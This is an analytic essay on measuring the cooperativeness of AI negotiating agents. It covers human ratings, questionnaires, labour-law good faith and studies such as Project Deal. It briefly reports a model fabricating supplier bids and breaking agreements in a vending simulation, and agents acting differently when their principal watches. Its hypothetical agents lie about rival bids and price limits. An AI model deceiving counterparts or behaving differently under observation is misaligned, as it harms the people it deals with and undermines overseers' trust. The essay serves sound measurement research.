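# Human ratings as a yardstick for the cooperativeness of AI agents

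## Why use human ratings to validate a measure of AI cooperativeness?

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks such as bargaining for a person or firm without asking for approval at every step. In 2022 Walmart used an automated platform from Pactum to negotiate supplier contracts that its human negotiators could not have handled one by one (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). In December 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let agents trade its employees' belongings for a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without human intervention once trading began.

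Anyone who has an agent bargain for them, or bargains with one, has reason to ask how cooperative it is: whether it looks for terms that suit both sides, makes true statements and keeps its promises. Researchers often measure this in games, which are cheap to run and easy to repeat. But a game score is of little use unless it reflects how the agent behaves outside the game, and checking that requires measuring that behaviour too. One way is to ask people who dealt with the agent, or watched it, what they thought of it.

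### Twenty purchasing agents

A hypothetical research group has twenty AI purchasing agents. Each plays a bargaining game against a partner and receives a cooperativeness score from 0 to 100. Each then negotiates packaging supply contracts for a manufacturer, covering price, delivery dates and payment terms. Does an agent's game score predict how it behaves with the suppliers?

The game score is the *predictor*, and whatever the group records about the agent's behaviour in the contract talks is the *criterion*. Collecting both for all twenty agents and comparing them is a *validation study*. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called this kind of check criterion-oriented validation. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, where the question is whether an evaluation score predicts performance in real deployment.

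The usual summary of such a study is the *validity correlation*:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is agent *i*'s game score, $y_i$ is its criterion score, and the bars mark averages over the twenty agents. *r* is close to 1 if agents that score above average in the game also score above average in the contract talks by a proportional amount, and near 0 if the two scores have no linear relation.

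A correlation of .40 is fairly ordinary in personnel testing. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) illustrates it with 400 hypothetical workers. Of the 100 with low test scores, 47 turn out to be unacceptable at the job, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. Such a test is useful, but its predictions are far from certain, since 2 of the low scorers turn out to be superior. With only twenty agents, the correlation itself is also uncertain. By the standard approximation, an observed correlation of .40 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.05 to .72. Because that interval includes zero, it would remain possible that the game score has no predictive value.

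The group could fill the *y* column with either objective results or ratings. Objective results are things it can record without asking for anyone's opinion, such as the price, whether the parties signed, and whether the manufacturer later kept to the contract. Ratings could come from three kinds of people. The *principal* is the purchasing manager on whose behalf the agent bargained. The *counterpart* is the supplier's sales manager, who negotiated for the other side. An *observer* is someone with no stake in the contract who reads the transcript afterwards. Researchers have already built questionnaires for collecting such ratings, including the perceived-cooperativity scale in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026).

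### Where objective results mislead

An agent that regularly pays suppliers more than other agents do may be generous, or it may just be bad at bargaining. Project Deal shows how hard it is to tell from prices. In two of the project's four parallel markets, Anthropic gave each participant an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Haiku would score as more generous on price, but its sale of a lab-grown ruby looks much more like weak bargaining than kindness. Haiku opened at $40 and came down to $35, while Opus, selling the same ruby, opened at $60 and let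 rival buyers bid it up to $65.

A later model shows the same confusion more starkly. The testing firm Andon Labs runs a simulated vending-machine business in which an agent has to buy its stock from suppliers. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the testers found no deceptive conduct by Claude Opus 4.8, but that it wired roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor had. A purchasing agent like that would give its suppliers excellent terms, including the fraudulent ones.

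A failed negotiation is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the supplier cannot go below $10.40 a unit and the manufacturer has told its agent to pay no more than $10.00, so no price satisfies both. The agent explores larger volumes and longer contracts, finds nothing that closes the gap and breaks off the talks. It has bargained in good faith, with a real intention to agree and without deceit. Its negotiation is still recorded as a zero, whereas an agent that gets a deal at $9.90 by promising orders the manufacturer will never place is recorded as a success.

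The deal rate still has some value. Vaccaro and colleagues ran about 120,000 negotiations between agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and had another language model score each agent's instructions for warmth. Warmer agents reached agreement more often, but they took less for themselves when they did. So a group that used the deal rate as its criterion would find a positive correlation with warmth, while a group that used profit per deal would find a negative one.

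An agent can also get a good price by lying. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids and broke cooperative agreements with rival agents in Andon Labs' simulation. A buyer can use a fabricated bid to press a supplier for a lower price, and if this works, the accounts show only the lower price.

Luck also affects results, since one of the twenty agents may face a supplier with a monopoly while another faces six competing suppliers. Personnel psychologists have long made this complaint about sales figures and production records. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, notes that critics found such measures partial, and distorted by working conditions that the worker does not control. Viswesvaran and Ones (2005) point out that "objective" records still depend partly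 on human judgement. For example, someone has to decide whether a delivery two days late counts as a broken promise.

### Where ratings mislead

Ratings are a natural remedy to try, since a supplier knows whether she felt cheated and an observer can see a threat in the transcript. But Project Deal is a problem for ratings too, because the participants whom Haiku represented got measurably worse prices and didn't notice. On a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant a fair deal, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and participants with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 ranked their Haiku purchases and sales above their Opus ones.

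A principal can be content with an agent that served him badly. I would be cautious about the fairness figures because the two ends of the scale stood for unfairness to opposite parties, so deals that were unfair in different directions could average out to 4. The participants were also Anthropic employees who had volunteered. The rankings don't have the averaging problem, though, and they point the same way as the fairness figures.

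Ratings can also diverge from results for reasons that can't be determined afterwards. In a small pilot in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), a model judge (a language model that rates transcripts in place of a person) rated AI sellers higher than human sellers on empathy and on finding out what customers needed. Yet none of the ten AI conversations ended in a sale, and human sellers made all three of the pilot's sales. This is weak evidence against the ratings because the comparison mixes up the quality of the conversation with the kind of seller, and the paper warns against reading much into it.

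Human raters' feelings about the person they are rating can affect their ratings. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists a supervisor's liking for a subordinate, prior expectations and shared ethnicity among the things that influence ratings of job performance. Psychologists spent decades redesigning rating forms to correct such errors, but according to the National Research Council, the new formats had no consistent effect on them.

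### The criterion problem

Personnel psychologists call this difficulty the *criterion problem*. It is easier to build a test than to find a sound measure of what the test should predict. For example, during the Second World War the US Army Air Force sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their test results. Every man in the lowest of nine score bands failed the course, compared with 23.9% of those in the highest, so the tests predicted training results well. The Navy's psychologists, under Captain John Jenkins, also wanted to know about combat performance. They asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name two men on whom they "would be glad to fly wing" and two whom they would not want flying wing on them. The tests hardly predicted these nominations.

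The tests may have picked good students who were not especially good in combat, or the pilots may have named their friends. The men who reached combat may also have all done well enough on the tests that little difference remained to be found. The Army's separate study used other combat criteria, including photographs of bombing strikes, and got the same result, so friendship is less likely to be the whole explanation. But the correlation alone cannot show which explanation is right. A research group that finds no relation between its game score and suppliers' ratings will have the same problem.

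Brogden and Taylor, in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias* (1950), complained that their colleagues insisted on validation while giving little thought to how they built criteria, and they sorted the ways in which a criterion can go wrong. Two of these matter most here. *Criterion contamination* is variation in the criterion that comes from something other than what it should measure. *Criterion deficiency* is a part of what it should measure that the criterion misses. Both faults can turn up in either kind of measure:

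| | Contamination | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The purchasing manager saw the agents' game scores before rating them, and marks the high scorers up. | The supplier rates the agent on the day of signing, before anyone knows whether the manufacturer will keep to the contract. |
| Objective results | The price of cardboard rises halfway through the study, and the agents that bargain later pay more. | The contract price is on file, but the false statement that secured it is not. |

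The manager who has seen the scores is an adaptation of SIOP's own example, a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions after learning that the employee did well on a reasoning test. It is a particularly bad case, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *T* be an agent's real cooperativeness in the contract talks and let *K* be a contaminant, say how pleasantly the agent writes. Suppose that the supplier's rating is simply *T* + *K*, and that the two parts are unrelated and vary equally. Then

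$$r(x, T+K) = \frac{r(x,T) + r(x,K)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the game score correlates .30 with real cooperativeness and not at all with pleasant writing, the study will find a correlation of .21, which makes the game look somewhat worse than it is. If the game also rewards pleasant writing, so that its score correlates .50 with *K*, the study will find .57, nearly double the true figure, and the group will think well of a game that mostly measures style. Contamination does the most harm when the contaminant is correlated with the predictor, a point the National Research Council takes from Brogden and Taylor.

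A deficient criterion, one that leaves out part of cooperativeness, can make a useful measure look worthless. Suppose cooperativeness consists of concessions and truthfulness in equal parts, unrelated to each other, and the game score correlates .50 with truthfulness and zero with concessions. The score then correlates about .35 with cooperativeness as a whole, but zero with a price record that reflects only concessions. A group that relied on the price record would discard a game it could have used to identify agents that make false statements.

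### Two views of what ratings are for

We can call something a contaminant only if we already know what the criterion should contain. In 1949, Robert Thorndike wrote of an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal that any practical measure only approximates. Gottfredson answers that there is usually no such standard to check a criterion against, and that choosing a criterion comes down to judging which kinds of performance an organisation values. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) likewise describes a field that had come to recognise several perspectives on performance and the competing values behind them. The competing values are fairly easy to name for cooperativeness.

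On one view, the *treatment view*, cooperation depends partly on how others are treated and feel treated. An agent that leaves a supplier humiliated is not cooperative, even if the price was fair and everything it said was true. The supplier's rating therefore belongs in the criterion because it measures part of cooperativeness itself. Vaccaro and colleagues took this view when they made the counterpart's subjective value, roughly the impression the agent left, one of the four criteria in their competition.

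How people feel about an agent also helps predict whether they will choose to play with it again. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022), McKee, Bai and Fiske had 301 people each play a coin-collecting game with one of four trained agents, rate the agent, and then choose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The ratings predicted that choice better than the player's own score did, accounting for about 24% of the variation compared with 10%. The agents were small game-playing networks that exchanged no words with the players. Vaccaro and colleagues have since found that warmer language agents leave their counterparts with higher subjective value, but they did not test whether those counterparts would choose to deal with the agents again.

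The rival *conduct view* holds that an agent is cooperative because of what it does, which includes its offers and disclosures, the truth of its statements, and the promises it keeps. A rating is then evidence of cooperativeness, often informative and sometimes wrong. Undetected lies are the strongest support for this view. If agent 12 invents a rival bid and the supplier never finds out, she may rate it very highly, but it seems odd to say that her good opinion made the agent more cooperative. A subtler example comes from two of the studies by McKee and colleagues, where people tended to prefer the partners they judged less competent. One player described a partner as "easy to pick on". A partner who is liked for being easy to exploit is not obviously cooperative for that reason.

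A defender of the treatment view can say that only informed feelings count, meaning what the supplier would feel if she knew about the invented bid. That handles the lie, but whether the agent was cooperative then depends mostly on its conduct. The conduct view still relies on human judgement, because people have to decide which conduct the coding scheme counts as cooperative, such as whether revealing a deadline is a courtesy or a pressure tactic.

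The dispute affects how the twenty agents' results should be interpreted. Suppose the game score correlates .40 with the suppliers' ratings and close to zero with a careful coding of offers, disclosures and kept promises. If the treatment view is right, the game measures something real about how the agents treat people, but if the conduct view is right, it probably measures charm and the ratings are contaminated. SIOP generally advises using several criteria, and here there is good reason to report them separately as well, because averaging them would make the answer depend on the weights chosen. Improper weighting is also on Brogden and Taylor's list of faults.

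## What do the questionnaires ask, and do they capture good faith?

On the treatment view, the form that suppliers use to rate the twenty agents should record how the supplier felt. On the conduct view, it should record what the agent did, in enough detail to distinguish an agent that bargained hard but honestly from one that never meant to agree. The group could use several published questionnaires, but none was designed to detect good faith.

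### The Subjective Value Inventory

The Subjective Value Inventory (SVI) is a 16-item questionnaire about how a negotiator feels after a negotiation. To develop it, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators to list everything that had mattered to them in one recent personal negotiation and one business negotiation. Half listed nothing about the objective terms of the deal, and the other half rated those terms no more important than their other concerns. The answers fell into twenty categories. Fifteen negotiation specialists then sorted forty cards with examples of these answers into piles. A statistical analysis of which cards they put together produced four groups, which became the four parts of the questionnaire.

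| Part | Examples from the sorting task | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental outcome | "winning", getting a refund for a defective product | The rater's own result |
| Self | saving face, doing the "right thing" | The rater's own pride and behaviour |
| Process | being listened to | The counterpart's conduct, as the rater felt it |
| Relationship | trust, no damage to the relationship | The rater's feelings about the counterpart |

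Only the process part comes close to describing what the other side did, and even there the card about listening described a feeling, "party feels counterpart is listening". Doing the right thing, which sounds like good faith, belongs to the self part and refers to the rater's own behaviour, so a supplier who was honest with a dishonest agent could give a high answer there.

*Subjective Value Inventory (SVI)* (2005), a classroom copy of the questionnaire, has negotiators answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The first item begins "How satisfied are you with your own outcome". Negotiators can mark an item as not applicable, and the instructions urge them to answer as much as they can even if they reached no agreement. The SVI can therefore be used for failed negotiations, which a deal rate records only as zeros.

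The validation work was careful for a questionnaire of this kind. Curhan and colleagues used the answers of 141 business students to choose the 16 items from more than sixty drafts, then tested the structure on another 272 students. A one-dimensional model fitted poorly. The best model had three dimensions (outcome, self and rapport), with rapport split into process and relationship. In a further study, 104 master's students negotiated a fictional sale of recycling equipment. The points they earned correlated with their feelings about the outcome but not with the self, process or relationship scores, so most of the SVI does not simply repeat the objective result. The process score correlated most strongly with a separate measure of procedural fairness, and the relationship score with a measure of respectful treatment. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft found in *The objective value of subjective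 value* (2010) that SVI scores also predict something about later dealings.

A supplier's SVI score may reflect the supplier's own bargaining as well as the agent's. In *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change* (Urmi, 2026), 50 pairs of people bargained by chat over a job offer. Halfway through, one member of each pair learned that the fallback they would have without a deal had changed. People whose own messages then became more positional (more about claiming value for themselves than solving a shared problem) reported lower subjective value and less rapport, even after the analysis controlled for the points they and their partners had earned. Their partners may well have become more positional too, and the analysis did not separate the two effects. But taking a firm position isn't bad faith, and a score that falls whenever talks become firm would penalise honest hard bargaining.

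### Scales for teamwork with AI

Judging by its name, the perceived-cooperativity scale seems better suited to the purchasing agents. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* presents it with a second questionnaire, the Teaming Perception Scale (TPS). People answer both from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree), and each has a version for rating a human partner.

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale (PCS) measures a partner's perceived ability and willingness to contribute to a single joint task. It takes eight features of a good partner from earlier work on joint activity, such as being dependable and open to direction, and puts them into everyday statements that begin "I had the feeling that", such as "the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve" and "the agent was able to incorporate information I shared". The TPS has nine items, three about the team ("The agent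 and I were a team"), three about the rater's own contribution ("I supported the agent") and three about the agent's ("The agent supported me"). The TPS draws on evolutionary theories that define cooperating as accepting a disadvantage so that someone else benefits.

The developers used factor analysis to check whether the items measure what they were meant to. This technique looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that would explain why some answers go together. With a single dimension, the model is

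$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j F_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is rater *i*'s standardised answer to item *j*, $F_i$ is how cooperative that rater found the partner, $\lambda_j$ (the loading) is how strongly the item reflects that view, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else that affected the answer. If the $\varepsilon_{ij}$ terms are unrelated across items, two items with loadings of .80 and .70 should correlate .56, the product of their loadings. Exploratory factor analysis estimates how many dimensions it takes to describe the data, and confirmatory factor analysis tests whether the observed correlations match those implied by a proposed model.

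For the PCS, one dimension was enough in the exploratory analysis. It fitted acceptably in most of the eight samples, but badly for one version of a chatbot. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of items, averaged .93 out of a possible 1. For the TPS, three dimensions always fitted better than one, but the items grouped differently in a card game than with chatbots, and the developers kept the grouping their theory predicted. Alpha for the three items about the rater's own contribution averaged only .55.

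The samples came from three studies with 409 people in total. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi, a card game in which partners can't see their own cards and use each other's hints to build sequences. Each student played with another person, with a program that followed rules derived from human play, and with a program that had learned by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards). Average PCS scores were 4.1 for the human partner, 3.7 for the rule-based program and 2.4 for the learned one. The students found out whether their partner was human before they filled in the form, which may account for some of the small difference between the first two. The study extends a pilot reported in 2024, which compared the two kinds of program, with a larger sample and revised items.

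These scores show that the PCS can separate partners who are easy to coordinate with from partners who are not. Hanabi rewards ease of coordination. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analysed earlier Hanabi games between people and three other AI agents. People's card plays failed 34.4% of the time with an agent that did not reason about intent when it chose hints, and 14.4% with the more successful of the two that did. An agent can give very clear hints without ever having to give up any of its own goals.

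None of the three studies involved bargaining between parties with opposed interests. Hanabi partners win or lose together. In the second study, 182 people checked encyclopaedia articles for errors with four versions of a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini. The version labelled "Conflicted" came closest to opposing the user because it also simplified the text, which interfered with the user's aim of correcting errors. But the chatbot had no stake in simpler text, so it had nothing to trade away. The third study asked 133 electric-car drivers to rate Tesla's trip planner, using only the PCS because the planner seemed too much like a tool to count as a teammate.

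The lack of conflict affected the scales. Students were unsure how to answer "The agent put aside its goals in favor of me", since in Hanabi the agent had no separate goals to put aside. The developers also dropped a fifteenth PCS item, on whether the agent could recognise that the partners had different approaches to the goal, because it fitted poorly with the rest in two of the three Hanabi conditions. Both items might have worked much better in a price negotiation. Students also rated their own contribution about equally high with all three partners (4.5, 4.7 and 4.6), although their ratings of the partner's contribution fell from 4.4 to 2.4. A supplier's rating of her own cooperativeness is therefore probably little use for judging the agent.

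The PCS also emphasises ability. Half of its fourteen items concern what the agent "could" or "was able to" do, and scores correlated .74 on average with perceived competence and .57 with perceived warmth. A highly capable agent that used its abilities against the supplier might still score well on many of these items. The developers say they still need to link the scores to objective signs of cooperative success, such as task performance and error rates.

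*The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest questionnaire, built because researchers kept inventing their own. An earlier survey of 81 studies of virtual agents had found 89 questionnaires, three-quarters of them reported in only one paper. The ASAQ covers 19 qualities, including believability, sociability and coherence, and has a 90-item version and a 24-item version. People answer from −3 (disagree) to 3 (agree). Each item has one wording for people who dealt with the agent and another for people who watched, which would suit observers reading transcripts. In the observer wording, one trust item is "The user can rely on" the agent. In a negotiation, the answer depends on whom we count as the user. A purchasing manager may be able to rely completely on an agent that lies to suppliers on his behalf.

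### What good faith means in labour law

American labour law applies the term "good faith" to real negotiations, even though it can sound too vague to put on a questionnaire. The National Labor Relations Act requires employers and unions to bargain with each other, and Section 8(d) requires them to "meet at reasonable times and confer in good faith". The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, quotes those words in *Garden Ridge Management, Inc* (2006).

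The Board's guide for employers, *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, gives examples of what employers may and may not do. An employer may bargain hard as long as it is trying in good faith to reach agreement. It may not engage in "surface bargaining", which means negotiating without intending to agree. It also may not refuse to meet at reasonable times, withhold relevant information that the union requests, declare a deadlock that doesn't exist or refuse to sign an agreement it has reached. The matching guide for unions, *Collective bargaining*, contains many of the same prohibitions.

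Good faith does not require either side to make concessions. In *Sign & Pictorial Union Local 1175 v. Nat'l Labor Relations Bd* (1969), a federal appeals court held that "firmness of a bargaining position does not constitute bad faith". An employer that refuses every request for a raise may therefore be within the law, while one that makes small concessions just to prolong the talks may be breaking it.

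Intentions are hard to see, so the Board and the courts usually infer them from the whole course of the negotiation. This is called the totality-of-conduct test. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1964) looked for "a fair mind and a sincere purpose to find a basis of agreement". It held that isolated acts or statements do not undo good faith when the conduct as a whole meets the standard, and it was not persuaded that the employer had bargained in bad faith. Conduct as a whole can also indicate bad faith. Judge Butzner describes a case in which a company rejected contract terms that it had accepted before a strike. From this and other conduct, the Board inferred that the company was not sincerely trying to reach an agreement, and the company challenged the finding in court.

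Some acts, however, can be violations on their own. In 1962, Justice Brennan wrote for the Supreme Court about an employer that changed terms still under negotiation without first consulting the union. The Board had found this to be a violation, while expressly making no finding that the employer's conduct as a whole showed bad faith. Such changes are still on the Board's list of prohibited acts, with a few exceptions.

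The purchasing agents have no such duty, and a manufacturer can normally walk away from a supplier whenever it likes. But the labour-law standard shows that firmness and good faith can be judged separately, and it names specific acts raters can look for.

### Where the questionnaires fall short

The PCS and TPS contain items that sound close to several parts of this standard, but each leaves out something important:

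| Good faith | Closest PCS or TPS item | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to reach agreement | "the agent tried to solve problems that arose during our cooperation" | An agent can solve minor problems while stalling on the contract. |
| Meets at reasonable times | "the agent kept me informed about its actions" | An agent can send regular updates and postpone every meeting. |
| Provides relevant information | "the agent was able to indicate the most important information" | An agent may be able to do so and still keep the order volume to itself. |
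| Signs what it agreed | "the agent was dependable" | A supplier may only mean that it replied on time. |
| Is free to stand firm | "The agent put aside its goals in favor of me" | An honest agent that cannot pay more gets a low score. |

No item on either scale concerns whether the agent told the truth. The SVI covers trust, but a supplier who never discovers that agent 12 invented a rival bid has no reason to report less trust. The SVI's process part comes closest to the legal standard because it measures whether the supplier felt heard and thought the procedure was fair, but an agent that only pretends to negotiate can also leave that impression.

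For example, suppose the manufacturer has already decided to stay with its current packaging supplier but tells agent 15 to keep a second supplier talking so that it has a price to compare. Agent 15 replies quickly, addresses every concern and suggests further meetings. Agent 7, the honest buyer from the earlier example, could not go above $10.00 a unit and ended the talks when nothing closed the gap. Agent 15 could easily get better scores than agent 7 on all the questionnaires described here, although only agent 7 bargained in good faith.

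### Global and behavioural items

One way to fix this is to ask about specific acts. A *global* item, such as "The agent was fair", leaves the supplier to decide what fairness means and which parts of the negotiation count. Someone else can check a *behavioural* item, such as "The agent withdrew an offer it had already made", against the transcript, and two raters who disagree can look at the same message to find out why.

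People can classify bargaining behaviour quite consistently. In the job-offer experiment, one researcher sorted all the chat contributions into cooperative, positional and neutral, and a second independently sorted a fifth of them. Urmi reports a kappa of .9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both coders belonged to the research team, though, and had only three broad categories to apply. Suppliers without training might agree less often, especially about acts whose meaning depends on context.

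Behavioural items can also mislead when the context is missing. An agent may withdraw an offer because the price of cardboard has jumped or because the offer's deadline has passed. A count of withdrawals would not distinguish these from a withdrawal meant to wear the supplier down. This is why conduct should be judged as a whole, and it is a reason to keep one global item on the form. Better wording won't remove a rater's bias either, as personnel psychologists found when they redesigned their forms.

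A form for the packaging suppliers could ask about the acts first and the overall judgement afterwards. The supplier would answer items 1 to 7 with "yes", "no" or "can't tell" and copy in any message that supports a "yes" or "no".

1. The agent replied to each of our proposals within two working days or told us when it would reply.
2. When the agent rejected a proposal, it gave a reason or suggested an alternative.
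3. The agent gave us the information we requested to price the order, or explained why it could not.
4. The agent withdrew an offer or reopened a term that we had already settled. (If yes: what reason did it give?)
5. The agent made a factual statement that we know to be false.
6. The agent claimed that no agreement was possible while it still had proposals of ours to answer.
7. The written contract matched what we had agreed. (Leave blank if there was no agreement.)
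8. Taking everything together, the agent was trying to reach an agreement with us. (1 = completely disagree, 6 = completely agree)
9. We are satisfied with the terms, or with the decision not to sign. (1 = completely disagree, 6 = completely agree)

Good faith, as used here, excludes deceit, so item 5 covers false statements, which have no separate entry in the Board's guide. No item lowers the score for refusing to concede. Item 9 lets the supplier record disappointment with the price, and the group should report it separately instead of adding it to the other items. Someone should check the transcript before a "yes" on item 4 counts against the agent.

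Agent 7 would do well on this form even though it reached no deal. Agent 12's invented bid would show up under item 5 only if the supplier found out about it. Agent 15 might pass every item, because the clearest evidence against it is in the manufacturer's instructions, which the supplier never sees.

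## What can principals, counterparts and observers each judge?

The purchasing manager knows what agent 15 was told to do, and an observer could find out by reading the instructions, but the supplier doesn't know. So the group has to work out what each rater can see and stands to gain before it sends out its form.

Suppose agents 7 and 9 each write "We can't go above $10.00 a unit" in a price negotiation. Agent 7 is telling the truth, but the manager has authorised agent 9 to go up to $10.80. The supplier can't tell the two cases apart because she doesn't know either limit. The manager knows the limit but may never read the message, since he receives only a contract or a note that the talks failed. An observer can tell only if someone supplies the limit. Neither the supplier nor the manager is a neutral judge of a statement that pushed the price down, because she wants a high price and he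 wants a low one.

Instructions to hide a limit are an ordinary part of bargaining. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a marketplace in which agents buy and sell for individual consumers, and each agent's prompt includes the instruction "Avoid revealing your true ceiling or urgency". An agent can obey by saying nothing about its ceiling or by stating a false one. A counterpart who hears a figure cannot tell whether it is true.

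### What principals noticed in Project Deal

Project Deal, which Anthropic published in April 2026, shows how well principals can judge agents whose negotiations they took no part in. Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. Anthropic then ran four copies of the market at once. Runs A and D used only Opus 4.5, and Runs B and C were the mixed markets. Only the deals in Run A led to real exchanges of goods, which participants learned after answering the survey.

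These principals had more information than most. They could follow Runs A and B on Slack, the company's messaging platform, and they saw their results from all four runs in the survey. A purchasing manager usually sees one contract from one negotiation and has nothing to compare it with.

In a regression on items that sold in at least two runs, Opus gained $2.68 as a seller and saved $2.45 as a buyer. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. Participants also completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals.

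Anthropic concluded that the people Haiku represented didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. That may be right, but the survey is weaker evidence for it than the nearly identical fairness ratings (4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku) suggest. Whether opposite errors could have cancelled out depends on which party is at which end of the scale, and the post doesn't say. Suppose that 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 meant unfair to the seller. Two participants who noticed every bad price might then answer like this:

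| Represented by | Selling a bike | Buying a lamp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 5 (price too low) | 3 (price too high) | 4 |
| Opus | 3 (price too high) | 5 (price too low) | 4 |

Both participants see exactly what happened, yet their averages are identical. With this coding, we could not tell from equal averages whether people noticed. If 1 instead meant unfair to the rater and 7 unfair to the other side, the Haiku participant would average 3 and the Opus participant 5, and the equal averages that Anthropic found would be evidence that people did not notice. Anyone with the individual answers could correct the buyer-and-seller version by subtracting 4 from each rating and reversing the sign when the rater was the seller. A positive number would then mean that the deal favoured the rater. The Haiku participant in the table would average −1 and the Opus participant +1.

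The other survey measures don't depend on this coding, but they are imprecise. Participants rated their satisfaction 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale when Opus represented them. The reported p-value of .378 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to +0.7, so the data are consistent with either no difference or a fairly substantial one.

Participants also ranked the four bundles of things their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had both models in the mixed runs, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time, so the rankings don't show whether people noticed the difference between the models. For 28 people, a sign test reaches the usual 5% threshold only if the split is at least 20 to 8. Even if 70% of such participants truly preferred their Opus run, a sample this size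 would fall short of that split nearly half the time.

The rankings also cover more than price. The principal can judge better than anyone else whether a deal suits his needs. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and neither the seller nor an observer could have known from the negotiation that this was a poor purchase.

But none of these questions is about how the agent treated the other side. When Haiku sold the folding bike for $27 less than Opus did, its principal lost that money and the buyer gained it. A principal's satisfaction could therefore fall when an agent makes concessions, whereas a measure of cooperativeness should rise.

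### Instructions, presence and control

The principal has an advantage over the supplier because he knows the agent's instructions, but he can't tell from them what the agent did. One Project Deal participant wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", because the buyers would be his coworkers. Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of a sale or on the price that buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and most of the gap disappeared after adjusting for this. Aggressive instructions may still have changed how the agents wrote, but a principal who saw only the prices wouldn't know.

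He could read along as the agent negotiates, but his presence may change how it behaves. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) examines how a user's presence alters an agent's behaviour in bargaining games, including the sale of a single item. If agents behave differently when their principal is present, his rating describes the agent's behaviour under supervision, which may not be what the suppliers usually encounter.

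Principals also have preferences that have little to do with how the agent bargains. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people each played three bargaining games in groups of three. They traded coloured chips whose private values differed from person to person. Each game offered one kind of help from the same underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An Advisor recommended a move that the player could change, a Coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a Delegate moved on the player's behalf without the player being able to veto it. Afterwards, 44% said they would want the Advisor in future, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none.

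Access to the Delegate helped the groups most. It raised the average share of the largest possible total gain that they achieved. The increase was .084, compared with .026 for the Coach and .006 for the Advisor. In an earlier experiment without AI help, the share had averaged .537. The Delegate's effect is uncertain, because its p-value rises from .033 to .10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help at once. Zhu and colleagues also report that delegation raised non-users' gains by 21.6%, although the interface hid from them who was using the AI.

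The preferences are informative even if the gains turn out to be smaller. All three kinds of help came from the same model, so people can't have preferred the Advisor because its model was more cooperative. Many who chose it gave control as a reason. A purchasing manager who rates agent 3 higher because it asks him before each offer may also be valuing control, and the suppliers would have no reason to agree with his rating.

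### Why a successful lie stays hidden

The supplier sees slow replies, reopened terms and the tone of a refusal, which the manager misses. Some of this never gets into the objective results either. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has AI models run a simulated business for a year and bargain with suppliers. Every model reached agreement in at least 96% of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers, so the agreement rate hardly separates the models. That rate also leaves out the 10.9% of negotiations that a model opened during the year and then abandoned, though a real supplier would know that the buyer had stopped replying.

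Lies are different. A lie works only if the listener believes it, and a listener who believes a statement has no reason to mark it as false. What suppliers can report is therefore

$$\text{lies reported} = \text{lies told} \times \text{share discovered}$$

If suppliers discover only one of an agent's ten lies, the agent gets one report, the same number as an agent that tells two clumsier lies and is caught in one. If agent 12 invents rival bids well enough, its record will look the same as an honest agent's. Asking more suppliers won't help, because they all lack the same information.

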